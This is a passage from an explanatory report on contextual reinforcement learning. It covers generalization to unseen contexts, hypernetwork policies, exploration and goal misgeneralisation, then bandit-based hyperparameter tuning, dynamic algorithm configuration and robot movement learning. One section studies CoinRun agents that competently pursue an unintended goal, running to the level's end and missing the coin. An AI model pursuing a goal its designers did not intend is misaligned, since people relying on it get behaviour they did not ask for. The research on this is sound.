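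### When the best training policy is the wrong one

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) argues that a large gap between performance in training contexts and in new ones comes partly from the goal of training, and not only from a network that has memorised the training levels and recognises too little in new ones. An agent can do worse in new contexts because it learned exactly the policy that is best in the old ones.

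Their example is a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map at the entrance. In the training zoos the robot can learn every map perfectly, so the map works every time and training favours it. But if the robot reads only 80% of unfamiliar maps correctly, it would do better in a new zoo by looking through the windows.

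In one experiment, the agent sees a picture of clothing in each episode and guesses what it shows. A correct guess ends the episode, and a wrong guess gives a reward of -1 and lets the agent try again. A standard algorithm, DQN, learned to give the same answer at every step, which is optimal on the training pictures because its first answer is right. On a new picture, if the first answer is wrong, the agent keeps repeating that answer. Two variants did equally well in training and better on new pictures. One guessed at random after a mistake, and the other tried answers in order from most to least likely.

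Suppose the agent's first choice is right for 80% of new pictures, its second for 15% and its third for 5%, and an episode allows ten guesses. Repeating the first choice gives an average of 0.2 × 10 = 2 wrong guesses per picture. Trying the choices in order gives 0.15 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.25. With only one guess, the two policies would score the same, which is why the problem does not arise in ordinary classification.

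Ghosh and colleagues model generalization to unseen contexts as a POMDP. After training, many complete MDPs fit everything the agent has seen. They agree in the training contexts but differ elsewhere. The agent can hold a belief over these MDPs, and a test episode then works as if one had been drawn at random from that belief without the agent knowing which. The paper proves that if the agent's prior belief was right, a policy's expected test return equals its return in this *epistemic POMDP*, so called because the uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge.

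In the previous section, the agent could not see the context. Here it may see all of it. For example, the robot has a map that shows exactly where the otters are, and its only problem is that it doesn't know how to read the map. Memory is useful here too, but for a different purpose. It lets the agent notice that it misread the map.

The LEEP algorithm approximates the best policy for the epistemic POMDP with an ensemble of policies, and it improved test returns on several Procgen games. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* finds an effect that fits the same argument in agents that learn by copying demonstrations. Some demonstrators had part of the task's information hidden from them, so they had to explore. Agents that copied them did better on unseen maze and heist levels than agents that copied fully informed demonstrators.

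The argument covers only how an agent should act when its network may misjudge a new context, not how to make such misjudgements rarer. It also applies only when the agent can recover from a mistake or choose a safer route.

### Does it help to show the agent the context?

A context-blind policy without memory has to take the same action in the same state whatever the context. *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies* (Beukman, Jarvis and colleagues, 2023) shows when this matters, using an agent that has to reach a circular target whose position is the context. If the possible targets overlap, a context-blind agent can go to the overlap and do nearly as well as one that knows the target. If they lie in different directions, it has to visit them one after another, and its return can be far lower.

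Mráz and Biedenkapp report that, in Benjamins and colleagues' experiments with CARL, agents that trained on many contexts without observing them tended to learn robust behaviour that was not optimal everywhere. Agents that received the context as extra inputs could in principle adapt perfectly, but sometimes needed different training settings to do so.

Giving a network the context as an extra input works badly for some contexts. Suppose the context $c$ is 1 or −1 and the best action is $c \times s$, where $s$ is the state, as with a robot whose motors may be reversed. A network that takes $s$ and $c$ as inputs first computes weighted sums of them, so it has to construct the product using its nonlinear activations. A network whose weights depend on $c$ can represent the product directly.

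Beukman and colleagues built the *Decision Adapter* on this idea. A second network, a *hypernetwork*, reads the context and outputs the weights of a small module inside the policy network. If $x$ is the list of values that reaches the module, the module passes on

$$x + A\big(x;\, h(c)\big),$$

where $h(c)$ are the weights that the hypernetwork produced and $A$ is the module's computation. The hypernetwork is the same for all contexts, so experience in one context can change how the agent acts in others.

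In one experiment, agents trained on a simple control problem with context values of −5, −1, 1 and 5 were tested at 201 values from −10 to 10. The context-blind agent failed, agents with the context as extra inputs did reasonably well, and the Decision Adapter did best. Its advantage was clearest beyond the training range.

In cart-pole with varying pole lengths, the adapter and the extra inputs were about equally good. A second test added irrelevant numbers to the context, which were always 1 in training and always 0 in testing. With 20 such numbers, the agent with extra inputs performed much worse, while the adapter still did well with 100. A likely reason is that training on an input that is always 1 doesn't teach a network to ignore it, so changing it to 0 disturbs everything computed from it. The test is harsh, since real irrelevant variables rarely all change together, but the ranking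 was the same when the numbers varied randomly around 1 in training and around 0 in testing. The adapter takes longer to train, and noise in the context reduces its returns.

*Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (Benad, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) separates tasks by whether one policy can work in all contexts. In some tasks only quantities such as gravity or friction varied, while in others the context could reverse or swap the controls, or otherwise change which action was right. Each agent trained on 20 contexts. The scores below are rescaled by the range of possible returns in each task and cover the training contexts as well as new ones inside and outside the training range.

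| Agent | One policy can serve all contexts | Contexts need different actions |
|---|---|---|
| No context, no memory | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| No context, with memory (Amago) | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Context as extra inputs | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Decision Adapter | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Context inferred from recent steps (DMA*-SH) | 0.76 | 0.80 |

Seeing the context nearly doubled an agent's score when no single policy could serve all contexts, but made no difference when one could. An agent with memory scored almost as well without seeing the context, as the binary example in the previous section would suggest. Benad and colleagues' method, DMA*-SH, scored highest, also without seeing the context. It learns to predict the next state from recent steps, and uses a hypernetwork trained for that prediction to adjust its policy.

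### Learning about nearby contexts from one

These agents all trained in several contexts. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar, 2025) examines what an agent can learn about other contexts by training in only one, if it also knows how the physics changes with the context.

In the earlier cart-pole example, a push of 10 newtons left a pole of length 0.50 rotating at about 0.28 radians per second after one step. The equations also give the derivative: near that length, the rate falls by about 0.55 for each unit of extra length. The agent can therefore use the recorded step to estimate what would have happened at length 0.55, without running it. The estimate is 0.249 radians per second, and the true value is 0.251. The same straight-line estimate is less accurate at length 0.75, where it gives 0.14 and the true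 value is 0.18.

In general, let $c_0$ be the training context, $s'$ the next state the agent saw, and $f^c$ the function that gives the next state in context $c$. The invented next state for a nearby context is

$$\bar s' = s' + \frac{\partial f^{c}}{\partial c}\bigg|_{c_0} (c - c_0),$$

with a similar correction for the reward. The method, *context sample enhancement*, adds such invented steps to the training data. An agent trained on them is approximately solving the *context-enhanced Bellman equation*. An ordinary Bellman equation states that the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the value of what follows. The enhanced version replaces the true transitions and rewards with their straight-line estimates. Chapman and colleagues prove that the resulting error in the values grows with the square of the distance from $c_0$, so halving the distance divides the error bound by four.

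The experiments compared the method with ordinary training in one context and with *domain randomisation*, which runs the agent in randomly chosen nearby contexts. In a pendulum task and two simulated robot tasks, invented steps worked about as well as real ones and usually much better than training in one context. There were exceptions, such as a running robot with target speeds above 2.6, where ordinary training did best.

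The method assumes that the agent sees the context and that transitions are deterministic. Its main practical weakness is that it needs the derivatives. Someone who has equations to differentiate can usually simulate the nearby contexts directly, so the method is most attractive when building each new environment takes a lot of resources or when there are too many context variables to sample well. Chapman and colleagues suggest the second use but have not yet tested it.

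### Changing the context during training

Mráz and Biedenkapp also try to get more out of a few training contexts. They change the context within each training episode, a method they call *dynamic context scheduling*. The pole might lengthen and shorten in a smooth wave, or jump to a new length at random moments. During tests, the context stays fixed.

They compared it with ordinary (static) training in three tasks: cart-pole with varying pole lengths, a two-legged walker with a payload in varying positions along its body, and a racing car with a payload shifted to one side. The walker and the car were each trained with only three payload positions. The table gives returns at the end of training, averaged over test contexts inside and outside the training range, with the best returns reached at any point during training in brackets.

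| Training | Cart-pole | Walker | Racing car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static, context visible | 429 (450) | 31 (134) | −86 (359) |
| Static, context hidden | 410 (463) | 92 (147) | 104 (618) |
| Best schedule, context visible | 468 (480) | 151 (193) | −35 (634) |
| Best schedule, context hidden | 463 (479) | 131 (176) | 592 (779) |

With static training, seeing the context appears to improve performance slightly in cart-pole and to harm it seriously in the walker. Mráz and Biedenkapp attribute the harm to overfitting, because the agent sees only three payload positions and fits its behaviour to them. Consistent with this, the agent scored 114 on positions within the training range, but −48 and −10 on positions beyond either end of it.

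The figures in brackets complicate the explanation. The two static walkers' best scores were 134 and 147, so the one that saw the context had learned a policy nearly as good as the other's and then lost it. Overfitting that builds up during training would produce this pattern, but so would unstable training, and the data can't separate the two. The researchers suspect late instability in the racing car, where agents that saw the context reached good returns but ended with negative ones. Training the walker on more payload positions, with the context visible, would be a more direct test. In cart-pole, though, static training did best with about three pole lengths and worse with 61, so adding contexts doesn't always help.

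The small advantage in cart-pole is even less certain. The middle halves of the ten runs overlap (402 to 451 with the context visible, 383 to 437 without), and the order reverses at the best point in training. The paper reports final returns because stopping at the best point would require knowing the test returns. But given the reversal, these results don't show whether seeing the pole length helps.

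The evidence for schedules is stronger, although the table's comparison is biased in their favour. The researchers picked each "best schedule" from about ten types, with several settings each, using the same final returns that the table reports. They made no such selection for static training. Still, when the context was visible, in every task at least 89% of the types beat static training. When the context was hidden, 70% to 78% of the types beat static training in cart-pole and the walker. The exception was a version of the racing task with the payload shifted forwards or backwards, where static training beat six of the nine types when the context was hidden.

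A changing context does not seem to help by pushing the agent into more varied situations. The researchers divided cart-pole's state space into 20,736 cells, and all methods visited between 6.5% and 6.9% of them. They conclude that schedules prevent the policy from specialising too narrowly, but they inferred this mostly by ruling out wider coverage and did not test it directly.

### Widening the states seen in training

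In other problems, wider coverage does help. An agent that has learned its task well sees few states in training because it always goes straight to the goal. Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2024) use a cross-shaped grid in *Explore-Go* to explain why this is harmful. The goal is at the centre, and each of four training contexts starts the agent at the end of a different arm, with a different background colour.

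Suppose an agent must reach the centre of a cross, and the background colour varies by context. If it always takes the shortest path, it sees each colour on only one arm, so the rule "on a blue background, go down" works as well in training as "go towards the centre". An agent that learns the colour rule may do anything when the colour is new. If the agent also explores the rest of the cross in each context, it sees every colour on every arm, and colour no longer predicts the right action.

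Explore-Go forces this wandering by starting each training episode with a random number of steps in which a separate policy explores and ignores the reward. The main agent then takes over from wherever that policy stopped, and learns only from the steps that follow. Averaged over 100 runs in the cross environment, PPO generalised to new colours with Explore-Go but not without it. Explore-Go also improved test returns on Procgen.

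An agent's actions don't affect the context, so exploring can't show it a background colour that is absent from its training contexts. But some test contexts may differ from the training contexts only in where the agent starts. If the agent can reach that starting state in training, learning the right action in every reachable state guarantees success. Success isn't guaranteed in other test contexts, where covering more states in training only makes the agent more likely to ignore irrelevant features.

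*Replay* can also make the training data more diverse. Many algorithms store past steps in a buffer and train on them repeatedly, so a diverse buffer can keep states that the current policy no longer visits. PPO learns mainly from steps taken by its current policy and can't freely reuse old ones. Explore-Go therefore changes where the agent starts and keeps the learning rule the same.

In the cross, a wrong rule about colour fits the narrow data, but data from more states shows that the rule is wrong. In cart-pole, the same pole angle and speed can require a different push when the pole is longer, and the agent would not learn this by visiting more angles and speeds at the old lengths.

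### Goal misgeneralisation

The agent that learned "blue means down" has the right goal but a wrong rule for reaching it. An agent can also act skilfully in new contexts but pursue the wrong goal, which researchers call *goal misgeneralisation*.

The standard example is CoinRun, a Procgen game. The agent starts at the left end of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward of 10 for touching a coin, which in ordinary levels is always at the far right. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents trained on these levels and then tested on levels with the coin in a random place. They still ran and jumped competently, but often missed the coin and continued to the end of the level.

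In training, "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earn the same reward in every level, so the reward could not favour the goal the designers intended. The usual Procgen test would not reveal the problem, because its levels come from the same generator and also have the coin at the end. An agent with the wrong goal could have a test return as high as its training return, and so a generalization gap of zero.

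In the same experiments, agents missed the coin less often when a larger share of training levels separated the two goals by putting the coin in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the test and varied how far the coin could be from the end. Training with coins spread evenly over the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to collect coins anywhere in it, because running to the end was no longer a reliable way to get the reward.

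A designer who can't foresee which wrong goal an agent might learn won't know which levels to add. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies a way of choosing training levels that doesn't depend on this knowledge. Ordinary training maximises the average return over levels. The alternative is to minimise the largest regret in any one level:

$$\min_{\pi} \max_{c} \Big[ V_c(\pi^*_c) - V_c(\pi) \Big],$$

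where $\pi^*_c$ is the best policy for level $c$.

Suppose the coin is out of its usual place in 1% of training levels. An agent that always runs to the end and misses the coin in those levels has an average return of 9.9 instead of 10, so training that only needs to get within 1% of the best average can stop there. But the agent's regret in each of those levels is 10, so a method that searches for levels with high regret will train the agent on many more of them. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can survive when training comes close to maximising average return, but not when it comes close to minimising the largest regret.

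Regret also works better here than the worst-case return, which the report used earlier to define robust policies. If the generator sometimes puts the coin where no agent can reach it, every policy has a worst-case return of zero, so we can't use it to choose between them. Regret in such a level is zero because even the best policy fails there.

In experiments on generated grid worlds, domain randomisation led to misgeneralised goals, and existing methods that choose levels by estimated regret were more robust. These methods did not always find the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, partly because they have to estimate the best possible return in each level. They can also choose only among levels that the generator can produce. If the generator always puts the coin at the end, both goals earn the same reward in every level, so no method of choosing levels can distinguish them.

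## How are contextual models used to tune hyperparameters?

LinUCB has a number α that sets the size of its exploration bonus, and SquareCB has a number γ that sets how strongly it avoids arms with low predicted rewards. Settings like these are called *hyperparameters*. The best-known example is the learning rate, which determines how far a neural network's weights move at each training step. Others are the number of layers in the network and the choice of training algorithm. A *configuration* assigns a value to every hyperparameter.

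The only sure way to evaluate a configuration is to train a model with it, which can take hours or days. A tuning program therefore has to decide which trials are worth the computing time, and both bandits and MDPs can model that decision.

### Each configuration as an arm

If there is one dataset and the settings stay fixed during training, tuning is an ordinary bandit problem. Each configuration is an arm, and pulling an arm means training a model with that configuration. *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) treats tuning this way and builds on an older algorithm, *successive halving*. Successive halving gives every configuration a small training budget, discards the worst ones, gives the rest a larger budget, and repeats until one is left. The original version discards half of the configurations each time, while Hyperband normally discards two thirds.

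Suppose that full training takes 81 epochs (passes through the training data) and that the program starts with 81 random configurations.

| Round | Configurations | Epochs for each | Epochs in the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 27 | 3 | 81 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| 4 | 3 | 27 | 81 |
| 5 | 1 | 81 | 81 |

The total is 405 epochs, compared with 6,561 for training all 81 configurations fully. If the program continues training its partly trained models in each round instead of starting again, it needs 297.

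With the same 405 epochs, the program could fully train only five configurations. If one configuration in 20 is good, a random sample of five includes at least one good one 23% of the time, and a random sample of 81 does so 98% of the time.

Successive halving can also drop a good configuration too early. One with a low learning rate may improve slowly and look bad after one epoch, even if it would have produced the best model. Nobody knows beforehand how long good configurations take to stand out, so Hyperband runs successive halving several times, varying the number of starting configurations and how long each is trained before the first cut. In the paper's example, the five runs start with 81 configurations for 1 epoch, 27 for 3, 9 for 9, 6 for 27, and 5 for 81. The last run is random search without early stopping. Together the five runs try 128 configurations using as much computation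 as 21 full trainings. When Li, Jamieson and colleagues tuned a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, the run that started with 27 configurations was the best of the five, and Hyperband as a whole did nearly as well.

Hyperband addresses a *pure exploration* problem, in which only the final choice matters. The right measure is therefore *simple regret*, the gap in performance between the configuration it returns and the best one. In the clinic, regret adds up over patients because every patient who gets the worse drug adds to it. Tuning is different because the 80 discarded models are never used, and an epoch takes about as much computing time on a bad configuration as on a good one. An algorithm built for low total regret would spend most of its epochs on the configuration that looks best so far, and would learn too little about its close rivals.

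In Hyperband, each arm is a hyperparameter configuration. Training a model longer moves its error towards a final value, whereas pulling a slot machine's arm again draws another reward from the same distribution. There are also infinitely many arms, since a learning rate can be any positive number.

The main alternative to Hyperband is *Bayesian optimisation*, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next configuration. Hyperband was more than ten times faster than the Bayesian methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, but a Bayesian method with its own rule for early stopping did better on a set of house-number images. The two methods can be combined because Hyperband only decides how long to train each configuration. *Hyperparameter optimization in deep multi-target prediction* (2022) describes a successor that keeps Hyperband's budgets but uses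 Bayesian optimisation to choose the configurations once it has enough results.

### The dataset as the context

Hyperband starts from scratch on every new dataset. A company that trains the same kind of model for one customer after another would rather start from the configurations that worked for similar customers. Tuning then becomes a contextual bandit problem, where the context is a description of the dataset, such as its size and number of classes, and the arms are the configurations.

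Krause and Ong (2011) gave a general method for such problems in *Contextual Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*. A *Gaussian process* is a statistical model that gives a prediction and a standard deviation for any input. It relies on a *kernel*, a function that measures how closely the results for two inputs are related, here from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same). Krause and Ong define the kernel over pairs of a context $z$ and an action $\theta$, for instance by multiplying a kernel for contexts by one for actions:

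$$k\big((z,\theta),(z',\theta')\big) = k_Z(z,z')\; k_\Theta(\theta,\theta').$$

In a new context $z$, the algorithm picks the action with the highest value of

$$\mu(z,\theta) + \sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma(z,\theta),$$

where $\mu$ is the prediction, $\sigma$ its standard deviation, and $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus. This is LinUCB's rule with a more flexible model.

Suppose a new dataset has a similarity of 0.8 to an old one. On the old dataset, configuration A scored two standard deviations above average and B two below. Nobody has tried C, which has a similarity of 0.5 to A, or D, which resembles none of the others. With $\beta = 1$ and no measurement noise, the scores on the new dataset are:

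| Configuration | Old result | Prediction | Standard deviation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | 1.6 | 0.60 | 2.2 |
| B | −2 | −1.6 | 0.60 | −1.0 |
| C | none | 0.8 | 0.92 | 1.7 |
| D | none | 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |

The program starts with A, before it has any results on the new dataset. If the two datasets were unrelated, all four configurations would score 1 and the old results would make no difference.

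Krause and Ong also consider adding kernels instead of multiplying them. If the kernel is just the sum of a context kernel and an action kernel, the model assumes that a dataset raises or lowers the results of every configuration by the same amount. The best configuration is then the same for every dataset, so the context doesn't help in choosing one.

They tested the method on vaccine design and sensor management. Applying it to hyperparameters raises two difficulties. First, someone has to decide how similar two datasets are, although Li, Jamieson and colleagues mention a 2013 method that uses the results to learn how related the tasks are. Second, the time needed to fit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of results, so ten times as many results take a thousand times as long.

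A simpler approach is to start with configurations that did well on earlier datasets and then use ordinary Bayesian optimisation, as Feurer and colleagues did in a 2015 system. Li, Jamieson and colleagues left out the first step when they compared Hyperband with Bayesian methods in that system on 117 datasets, so their comparison doesn't measure how much the earlier datasets would have helped.

### Choosing an algorithm for each problem

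The context can also determine which algorithm to run, a problem called *algorithm selection* that Rice described in 1976. *Automated Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (Adriaensen, Biedenkapp and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of sorting. The best method may depend on the length of the list, so a program can choose the method by length. SATzilla chooses among programs that decide whether a logical formula can be true. It won several medals at the competitions for such programs in 2007 and 2009.

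Algorithm selection is a contextual bandit problem, but researchers often run every algorithm on every training problem in advance, which gives them full feedback and turns the task into supervised learning. *A Survey on Practical Applications of Multi-Armed and Contextual Bandits* (Bouneffouf and Rish, 2019) notes that this preparation can take too much computation to be practical. It describes a 2010 method by Gagliolo and Schmidhuber that treats the choice of algorithm as a bandit problem and learns while solving the training problems.

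### Changing a setting during the run

All of these methods choose a configuration and keep it, but the best learning rate often changes during training. For example, suppose a program looks for the lowest point of the curve $x^2/2$, starting at $x = 100$. At each step it measures the slope, with a random error of standard deviation 1, and moves downhill by the learning rate times the measured slope.

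- With a learning rate of 1, it gets close to the minimum in one step, but after that it keeps jumping around by about 1.
- With a rate of 0.1, it is still about 35 away after ten steps.
- The best fixed rate, about 0.48, leaves a typical error of 0.58 after ten steps.
- Rates of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on leave an error of 0.32, because they average the measurement errors.

If the measurements had no error, a fixed rate of 1 would reach the minimum in one step, so no schedule could do better. How much changing the rate helps therefore depends on the problem.

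Biedenkapp, Bozkurt and colleagues (2020) named the general problem in *Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* and modelled it as a contextual MDP. The context is the *instance*, the particular problem the algorithm has to solve, such as a dataset or a planning task. It stays fixed during a run. The state describes the algorithm's progress, for example the current error and the recent settings. The action is the new setting, and the reward measures progress or the time saved.

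The older, static problem is to find one configuration with the lowest average cost over instances. *Discovering Interpretable Multi-Parameter Control Policies for Evolutionary Algorithms Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes it as

$$\theta^* \in \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{i}\big[c(\theta, i)\big],$$

where $c(\theta,i)$ is the cost of running the algorithm with configuration $\theta$ on instance $i$. The dynamic version replaces the configuration $\theta$ with a policy. Eimer, Biedenkapp and colleagues (2021), in *DACBench*, distinguish the versions by what the policy can see:

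| The policy sees | Its choice | Corresponding model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | One configuration for all instances | Multi-armed bandit |
| The instance | One configuration for each instance | Contextual bandit |
| The instance and the state | A new configuration at each step | Contextual MDP |

The best dynamic policy is at least as good as the best fixed configuration, because a policy that sees the state can ignore it. But the best dynamic policy is often difficult to learn.

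### The first experiments

Biedenkapp and colleagues began with two artificial tasks with known best answers. In the first, the agent must reproduce the Luby sequence (1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, ...), which some logic solvers use to decide when to restart. Wrong choices lower the reward and lengthen the episode. About half of the sequence is 1s, so always choosing 1 is the best fixed policy.

The table gives results for three minimum episode lengths. A perfect policy scores 1 and random choices score 0.17.

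| Method | 8 steps | 16 steps | 32 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed setting | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Reinforcement learning, end of training | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Reinforcement learning, average over training | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| Search for one schedule, end of training | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

By the end of training, the reinforcement learning agent did better than the best fixed setting at every length. But it did worse at 8 and 32 steps when averaged over its 100,000 training episodes, so learning a dynamic policy is worthwhile only if the policy is then used for enough runs. The last row is for SMAC, a tuning program that searched for a single sequence of settings and ignored both the instance and the state. With six possible settings and up to 64 steps, there are about $10^{50}$ such sequences, and SMAC never found one as good as always choosing 1.

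In the second task, the right setting rises over time in half of the instances and falls in the other half, so no single schedule suits them all. A neural-network agent trained on 100 instances did almost as well on 100 new ones. Agents that stored their estimates in a table could not generalise to new instances, for the same reason that the cart-pole agent with a separate table for each pole length could not generalise to new lengths.

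### Real algorithms

DACBench includes artificial tasks and four real ones. In the first real task, the agent chooses how a planning program searches. Two more involve CMA-ES, an algorithm that repeatedly improves a population of candidate solutions. The agent adjusts the algorithm's step size in one and chooses among 4,608 combinations of its parts in the other. In the last, the agent sets the learning rate of a small neural network that reads handwritten digits.

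Dynamic policies do not always beat fixed settings on these tasks. CMA-ES already has an expert-written rule that adjusts its step size during the run. Eimer and colleagues found a 74.6% probability that this rule would beat any given fixed step size, but it did much worse on some kinds of problem. On the digit network, a policy that changed the learning rate at random did far worse than the best fixed rates. Eimer and colleagues conclude that good dynamic policies exist for this task but are rare, so a learner will find it hard to improve on a well-chosen constant learning rate.

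The best evidence that the state adds useful information to the context comes from planning. Adriaensen and colleagues report that a learned policy outperformed the best possible algorithm selector, which picks the best search method for each planning problem but cannot switch during the run. *Algorithm Control*, the final report of a German-funded project that Lindauer led from 2020 to 2024, also describes improvements for CMA-ES. Other attempts were less successful. One technique learns how long to keep each setting before changing it. It had cut training by a factor of up to 13 on other reinforcement learning problems but helped only moderately here.

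### Results from 2025 and 2026

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025) study why the learning is so difficult. The test problem is to guess a hidden string of $n$ bits when each guess reveals only how many bits are right. A genetic algorithm produces the guesses, and the agent sets $\lambda$, which controls how many variations the algorithm tries at each step. Theorists had already derived a good rule, $\lambda = \sqrt{n/(n-f)}$, where $f$ is the number of correct bits. For 100 bits, $\lambda$ rises from 1.4 when half are right to 10 when only one is wrong.

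The table gives the average number of guesses per bit for the best policy that each method found. DDQN is a refinement of DQN.

| Policy | 50 bits | 100 bits | 200 bits | 300 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule from theory | 5.45 | 5.83 | 6.17 | 6.28 |
| PPO, plain | 5.53 | 6.67 | 7.81 | 8.53 |
| DDQN, plain | 5.43 | 6.44 | 7.05 | 8.62 |
| DDQN, no discounting | 4.93 | 5.50 | 5.86 | 6.03 |
| DDQN, shifted rewards | 4.92 | 5.44 | 5.72 | 5.99 |
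| Near-optimal policy | 4.93 | 5.31 | 5.61 | 5.75 |

The plain agents settled on $\lambda = 1$ almost everywhere, so they had learned little more than a fixed setting. At 300 bits, plain DDQN needed 37% more guesses than the rule from theory.

Two small changes made DDQN better than the rule. The first was to stop discounting later rewards. At the standard rate of 0.99 per step, a reward 150 steps away counts for only 22% of its value. Good runs last about that long at 100 bits, so the agent had given too little weight to the final stage, where $\lambda$ matters most. The second change was to subtract a constant from every reward, which makes the actions the agent has tried look worse than the ones it hasn't, so it explores more. PPO did not find a good policy with either extra training or automatic tuning of its hyperparameters.

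These scores are for the best policies found at any point in training, and agents often lost good policies later. Nguyen and colleagues trained a separate agent for each string length, so the context played almost no part, and the experiment mainly tests how well an agent can use the state.

Benjamins and other researchers found in 2024 that policies trained on many instances beat policies trained on a single instance and tested on that same instance. In principle, the single-instance policies should be at least as good, so they probably got stuck during training. If training is this unreliable, a learned policy's failure to beat a fixed hyperparameter setting doesn't prove that the fixed setting is the best possible.

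*SOLAR* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to adjust the learning rate of a small language model with 130 million parameters. A policy multiplies the rate from a standard schedule by a factor that depends on the state of training. The final perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, was 22.79 with the trained policy, 25.21 with random factors, and 25.04 with the policy's random initial weights. Learning therefore clearly improved the policy. But both controls also disturb the standard schedule, so they don't show how much the policy would gain over that schedule alone.

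SOLAR's policy also learns during the run that it controls. Adriaensen and colleagues count a method as automated dynamic algorithm configuration only if it carries experience from one run to the next. This matters for the contextual model because a policy that starts over in every run learns nothing about how instances differ.

Dynamic algorithm configuration is still not a standard tool. *Revisiting Learning Rate Control* (2025) compares ways of setting learning rates that practitioners can use immediately, and leaves this approach out because it has no standard solvers.

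### Bandits that tune bandits

The work above uses a bandit or an MDP to tune some other algorithm, whereas papers on "hyperparameter tuning for contextual bandits" usually tune a contextual bandit algorithm itself, such as LinUCB, often with a second bandit.

*Hyperparameter Tuning for the Contextual Bandit* (Bouneffouf and Claeys, 2020) proposes two methods for tuning α, the exploration parameter of LinUCB. In each round of both methods, an upper-layer bandit picks a value of α, LinUCB uses it to choose an arm, and the reward updates both layers. In OPLINUCB, the upper layer is an ordinary bandit whose arms are the candidate values of α, while in DOPLINUCB it also uses the context to pick α.

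They compared OPLINUCB and DOPLINUCB with 100 fixed values of α on census records, where the learner had to predict whether a person earned over $50,000. Without any training data, OPLINUCB's total regret was 5,121. The best fixed value had 5,096 and the worst 5,216, only 2% apart, so there was little to gain from tuning. When the rewards changed every 1,000 rounds, DOPLINUCB had a regret of 13,569, against 15,331 for the best fixed value. When they changed every 10,000 rounds, the best fixed value did better, with 9,291 against 10,702 for DOPLINUCB.

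Ding, Hsieh and colleagues (2021) object in *Syndicated Bandits* that the best α drifts even if the problem stays the same, because a learner needs more exploration early on than later. OPLINUCB's upper layer assumes that each value of α has a fixed average reward, so it has no guarantee. They use EXP3 instead, a relative of Exp4 that does not need this assumption. They prove that, with $n$ candidate values, tuning adds at most

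$$2\sqrt{(e-1)\,nT\ln n}$$

to the regret of the best candidate. For 21 candidates and 10,000 rounds, this is about 2,100. In their simulations of that length, LinUCB's regret with the best α was only 313 or 357, depending on whether the arms' features changed between rounds, so the guarantee is informative only for much longer runs.

One way to tune several hyperparameters is to run a separate EXP3 for each. With three hyperparameters and ten candidates each, the bound on the regret from tuning grows as $3\sqrt{10T}$, or about $9.5\sqrt{T}$, compared with about $32\sqrt{T}$ for a single bandit over all 1,000 combinations. *Online Continuous Hyperparameter Optimization for Generalized Linear Contextual Bandits* (Kang, Hsieh and Lee, 2023) replaces the list of candidates with a continuous range. The upper layer of its algorithm concentrates on the regions that have given high rewards and restarts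 from time to time in case the best value has changed.

A website that tries a bad α on real visitors loses clicks it can't recover, so the upper bandit has to keep total regret low while it searches. Hyperband would be unsuitable because it isn't designed to do that.

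## How are contextual models used in robotics?

Robotics researchers use both contextual bandits and contextual MDPs. Throwing a ball at a target is a contextual bandit problem if the whole throw counts as a single choice with one score, much as a tuning program picks a configuration for a dataset and gets one score. A walking robot has to choose a new action many times a second, on ground it may not have walked on before, so its natural model is a contextual MDP.

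### A whole movement as one choice

In *contextual policy search*, the context is something the robot knows before it moves, such as the position of a target. The action is a list of numbers, $\omega$, that determines the whole movement, and the reward arrives at the end. Write $\mu(c)$ for the distribution of contexts and $R(c,\omega)$ for the average reward of movement $\omega$ in context $c$. The learner looks for the policy $\pi(\omega \mid c)$ with the highest value of

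$$J(\pi) = \int \mu(c) \int \pi(\omega \mid c)\, R(c,\omega)\, d\omega\, dc.$$

This is a contextual bandit with a continuous range of arms.

The numbers often describe a *dynamic movement primitive*, a formula that pulls each joint towards a final position like a damped spring, while an extra force shapes the path. A researcher can obtain the path by guiding the arm through one good stroke. The learner then learns only how to adjust the stroke, for example by changing each joint's final position and velocity and the duration of the movement, which makes 15 numbers for an arm with seven joints. During the movement, an ordinary controller keeps the arm on its path, and the learner makes no further choices.

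Real robots can't practise for long, because each trial takes time, wears the machine and often needs a person to supervise it. *Reinforcement Learning to Adjust Parametrized Motor Primitives to New Situations* (Kober, Wilhelm and colleagues, 2012) therefore describes a method that reuses earlier trials. For a new target, it combines the movements it tried for similar targets, giving more weight to those that went well. If it has no good results for similar targets, it varies the movement more. With this method, an industrial arm learned in 260 throws to hit any position on a dartboard to within 10 cm, the scatter caused by its imprecise release. Another arm learned to hit table-tennis balls fired by a machine, and its hit rate rose from 30% to 80% after about 100 balls.

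Giving good results more influence matters because quite different movements can hit the same target. Ignoring air resistance, a ball thrown from ground level at 10 metres per second lands 8.8 metres away whether it leaves at 30 degrees or 60. A program that averaged these two throws would choose 45 degrees and throw the ball 1.4 metres too far. Kober and colleagues recommend a cost function that clearly favours one of the solutions.

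### Contextual relative entropy policy search

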